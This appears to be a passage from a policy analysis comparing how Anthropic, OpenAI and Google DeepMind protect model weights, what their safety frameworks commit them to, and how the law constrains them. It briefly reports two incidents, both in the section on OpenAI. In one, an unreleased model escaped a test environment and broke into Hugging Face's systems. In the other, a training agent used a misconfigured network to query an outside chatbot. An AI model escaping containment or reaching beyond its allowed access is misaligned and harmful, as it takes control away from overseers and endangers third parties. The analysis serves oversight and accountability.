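An earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute, for its indicator on how companies treat risk, is more useful here because its criteria are explicit. They come from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which says a company should name the attackers its security is meant to stop and then adopt suitable measures, including protection against insiders. The institute found that Anthropic had clearly defined these attackers. It criticized OpenAI for offering only illustrative examples of controls, and Google DeepMind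 for naming RAND levels without specifying the measures for them.

The comparison is partly out of date because it used the policies of late 2025, before Google DeepMind published its examples for 2+. It is also partly too harsh on OpenAI, whose list appears in an appendix of illustrative safeguards but says OpenAI "will require" the security practices. The point about attackers still applies to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

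The *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* review, which gives the researcher's personal view and not GovAI's, focuses more on who can check the company's decisions. It finds the governance section thin because Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but does not specify when or what they would see. The reviewer contrasts this with Anthropic's commitment to seek outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions.

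The companies reply that detailed disclosure helps attackers, which is why Anthropic said it kept its 2024 outline general. Anthropic also removes passages from its public risk reports when it expects that publishing them would increase the risk of misuse. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes about its safeguards, to protect safety or its intellectual property.

Labs have good reason to withhold some details. If Anthropic published its exact limit on outgoing data, a thief would know how slowly to copy the weights without setting off an alarm. But that risk is a poor reason not to name the attackers a lab's security is meant to stop. Anthropic itself has published that ASL-3 does not claim to stop state agencies, and a state agency learns little it can use from that.

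The *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* analysis suggests other disclosures that would give little away. A company could report that skilled testers tried a particular attack and failed, publish its record of security incidents, or allow an outside audit with public results. Anthropic's experience suggests that companies could disclose more. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 document, the blogger Zvi credits the company with voluntarily disclosing a lot of new information, some of it "rather alarming".

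## Whether the promises bind

All three policies are voluntary, but a voluntary promise can still constrain a company if breaking it has consequences. For weight security, that depends on whether weak defences would stop a model's training or release, who can make exceptions or rewrite the rule, and whether anyone outside the company can enforce it.

### When weak security stops a model

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of these policies. OpenAI has the firmest condition on paper: it must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This condition doesn't require the safeguards to be in place, but OpenAI separately requires enough protection during development to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It must meet the same test before releasing a High model.

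Google DeepMind also makes further development or release depend on adequate security, but it decides for itself what is adequate. Anthropic has no such general rule. It must delay in only two of the situations in Appendix A, when it is clearly ahead or when all its competitors are careful. GovAI adds that Anthropic might not pause even if it failed to meet the commitments that don't depend on what competitors do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections.

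Senior executives apply these rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether development and release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the Trust must also approve any decision that rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger from other developers. This extra check is useful because a company with poorly protected weights would probably use that argument. At OpenAI, executives also have the final say, subject to the board.

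### Exceptions for what competitors do

Google DeepMind can treat its security as "adequate" if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as reported in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Anthropic never promised to follow its own SL4 recommendation, so it needs no exception. It writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

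OpenAI's exception is narrower than Google DeepMind's. OpenAI must first confirm that the competitor has acted as described. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Under Google DeepMind's version, several companies with equally weak security could each cite the others as the reason for not doing more.

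Both exceptions are harder to apply to weight security than to safeguards against misuse. Anyone with an account can test whether a competitor's model refuses dangerous requests. But companies keep the details of their defences against theft secret, so a competitor would have to rely on published claims, leaks or news of a break-in. A company that wants to use either exception can probably find some support for it, and outsiders will struggle to prove it wrong.

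### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 measures with broader standards. Alongside it, the company published an outline of 17 kinds of security control it planned to use, and labelled the descriptions "non-binding".

Three of the four controls that Anthropic highlighted when it activated ASL-3 were already in the outline: approval for access to the weights, a restriction of company devices to approved programs, and stricter code review. The fourth, a limit on outgoing data, was not in the outline. These are only four of more than 100 controls, so they do not show whether Anthropic also carried out the rest of its plans, such as planting fake weights to catch intruders.

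Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all insiders working for a state, along with any employee with access to the systems that process the weights.

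Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, the other danger that required ASL-3, it worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

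This is a weak defence of the exclusion. The argument that jailbreaks matter much more than theft would also excuse poor protection against criminal gangs, which ASL-3 does cover. A single theft can also give many people access to the model if the thief publishes the weights. The risk is lower because few employees have access, but each of them has far fewer barriers to get past than an outsider does.

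Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, ended the pledge to pause. GovAI points out that the pledge had always had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would put significant effort into arguing for US government action.

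Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must go beyond its existing protections only if it has a clear lead or its competitors do more. Previously, it started from strict safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. Version 3.0 also moved SL4 from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended the change in a blog post that GovAI summarises. He acknowledged that moving away from implied commitments to pause was the biggest change in the new version. He emphasised how much effort ASL-3 had taken and said that higher standards such as SL5 were not currently possible. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

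Some critics said they had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments. They complained that the company had let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was, and GovAI agrees that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. Others argued that the original pledge was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

GovAI's researchers reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but later became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the pledge and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third to a promise Anthropic would not keep in practice. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which explain why the company is going ahead and cover some models it uses only internally.

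GovAI still thinks the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Governments would have seen a pause by a leading developer as a credible warning, and they will not react the same way to a Risk Report that finds the danger too high but justifies release anyway. It also worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency.

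Anthropic has several times changed a rule at about the time it became difficult to follow. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed work. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its policy.

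The timing does not prove bad faith, since a company learns how hard a standard is to meet by trying to meet it. Anthropic did the work that its policy required for ASL-3, except for protecting against the insiders it had excluded. So the policy has influenced what Anthropic builds, but it has not stopped Anthropic from changing the next requirement.

Anthropic changes the policy through a published internal process, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes. It published five versions between February and July 2026. The last clarified that the acceleration test for automated research would not be met if AI greatly sped up the work but other factors kept overall progress constant. The weights of such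 a model could still be very valuable to a thief whose own research was less constrained by those factors.

### Anthropic's security goals

Anthropic partly replaced its firmer commitments with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. The company grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as hard commitments. It tries not to weaken goals simply because it has failed to reach them.

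One project tests what research would be like under extreme security, including on networks isolated from the outside. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more general security improvements. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal. It had built prototype environments, measured how much they slowed the work, listed the controls it would need, and begun putting some of them into production. It had not focused on matching physical security, such as protection for the buildings, because it prioritized other work. Anthropic planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but having a prototype does not mean that the weights are now on an isolated network.

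A second project checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic tried a prototype on the systems that serve its customers and began cryptographically signing all internal traffic of model outputs. The signatures revealed one rare, harmless fault. Such checks help detect tampering and might also expose a thief who disguised pieces of the weights as ordinary answers.

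Anthropic's broadest security goal is to make its internal systems much more secure by 1 July 2027. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. It also aims to have its central logs of critical AI development in place by 1 January 2027.

These dates may be too late. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the hardening deadline comes months later. If the models arrive before the hardening is finished, the Roadmap does not require Anthropic to wait for it.

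The Roadmap has made delays visible, which a vaguer promise would not have done. But outsiders can check only the dates and Anthropic's description of the results. Anthropic sets the goals and judges whether it has met them, so GovAI compares the arrangement to a company "grading its own homework". GovAI suggests that Anthropic could at least commit to a minimum level of staff or funding for the goals.

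### OpenAI and Astra

Astra was a harder test of OpenAI's framework in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

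The pressure had also grown in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any policy that ties safeguards to measured ability, including safeguards against theft, has this weakness, because the stronger protections do not apply if the company underrates a model.

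OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. These delays show that OpenAI's promises about safeguards had a practical effect.

There is less evidence on weight security. On 7 August, OpenAI announced better protection and encryption for model weights, but it added no details about either in its posts of 18 August and 1 September. The measures to contain the models would help somewhat, since a thief who compromised one system would find it harder to reach the internet or another internal network from it.

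It is also unclear whether OpenAI met its own condition for ending the halt. OpenAI may have specified a Critical standard internally, but it has not published one, so outsiders cannot check the new controls against it or tell which attackers the controls should stop.

OpenAI has yet to publish the promised revision of its framework, though it has since published two other documents on safety. In September, it proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

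日本時事新聞 also describes a failure of the new isolation. On 20 September, an AI agent in training used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the task. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. OpenAI was again willing to stop work, but the incident also shows that a system can fail soon after a company strengthens it.

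### Outside reviewers and the law

Outside reviewers have limited power over either company. Anthropic commissions a review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Anthropic must also get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The Trust can request a review in other cases and must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release.

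In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would work inside the company. OpenAI lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems as the subjects of their assessments, but not protection against theft.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, but the law does not set a minimum level of security. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $78 million that RAND cited as the cost of training GPT-4.

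The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and all three companies have signed it. Signatories must define which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and adopt measures that can stop them. They must also write a safety framework and carry it out. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaching the Act, and failing to follow the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act.

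Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet these laws: Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as that document and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which may go further than the law requires. So if OpenAI ignored the Preparedness Framework's halt at Critical, California could not simply treat that as a breach of the Frontier Governance Framework.

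Despite this separation, the law still applies to some statements made under the voluntary policies. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic could break this rule by lying in a Risk Report about protections relevant to such a risk, even though the report is part of its voluntary policy.

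OpenAI's legal framework is more specific about measures than about results. Its headings follow the Code's and cover protection of unreleased weights, secure interfaces to them, insider threats and outside testing. The measures listed include encryption, approval by more than one person, background screening, limits on how fast staff can query the weights, and restrictions on outgoing connections. OpenAI promises "appropriate" security but does not link stronger measures to more dangerous models. The most dangerous tier for cyberattacks has nearly the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but the legal framework has no matching halt to development, which can continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable.

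OpenAI can also rewrite its legal framework. Its legal department oversees updates, and a board committee sees the important ones. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore penalise OpenAI for breaking the framework in force at the time, but it cannot use SB 53 to stop the company from adopting a weaker one that still covers what the law requires.
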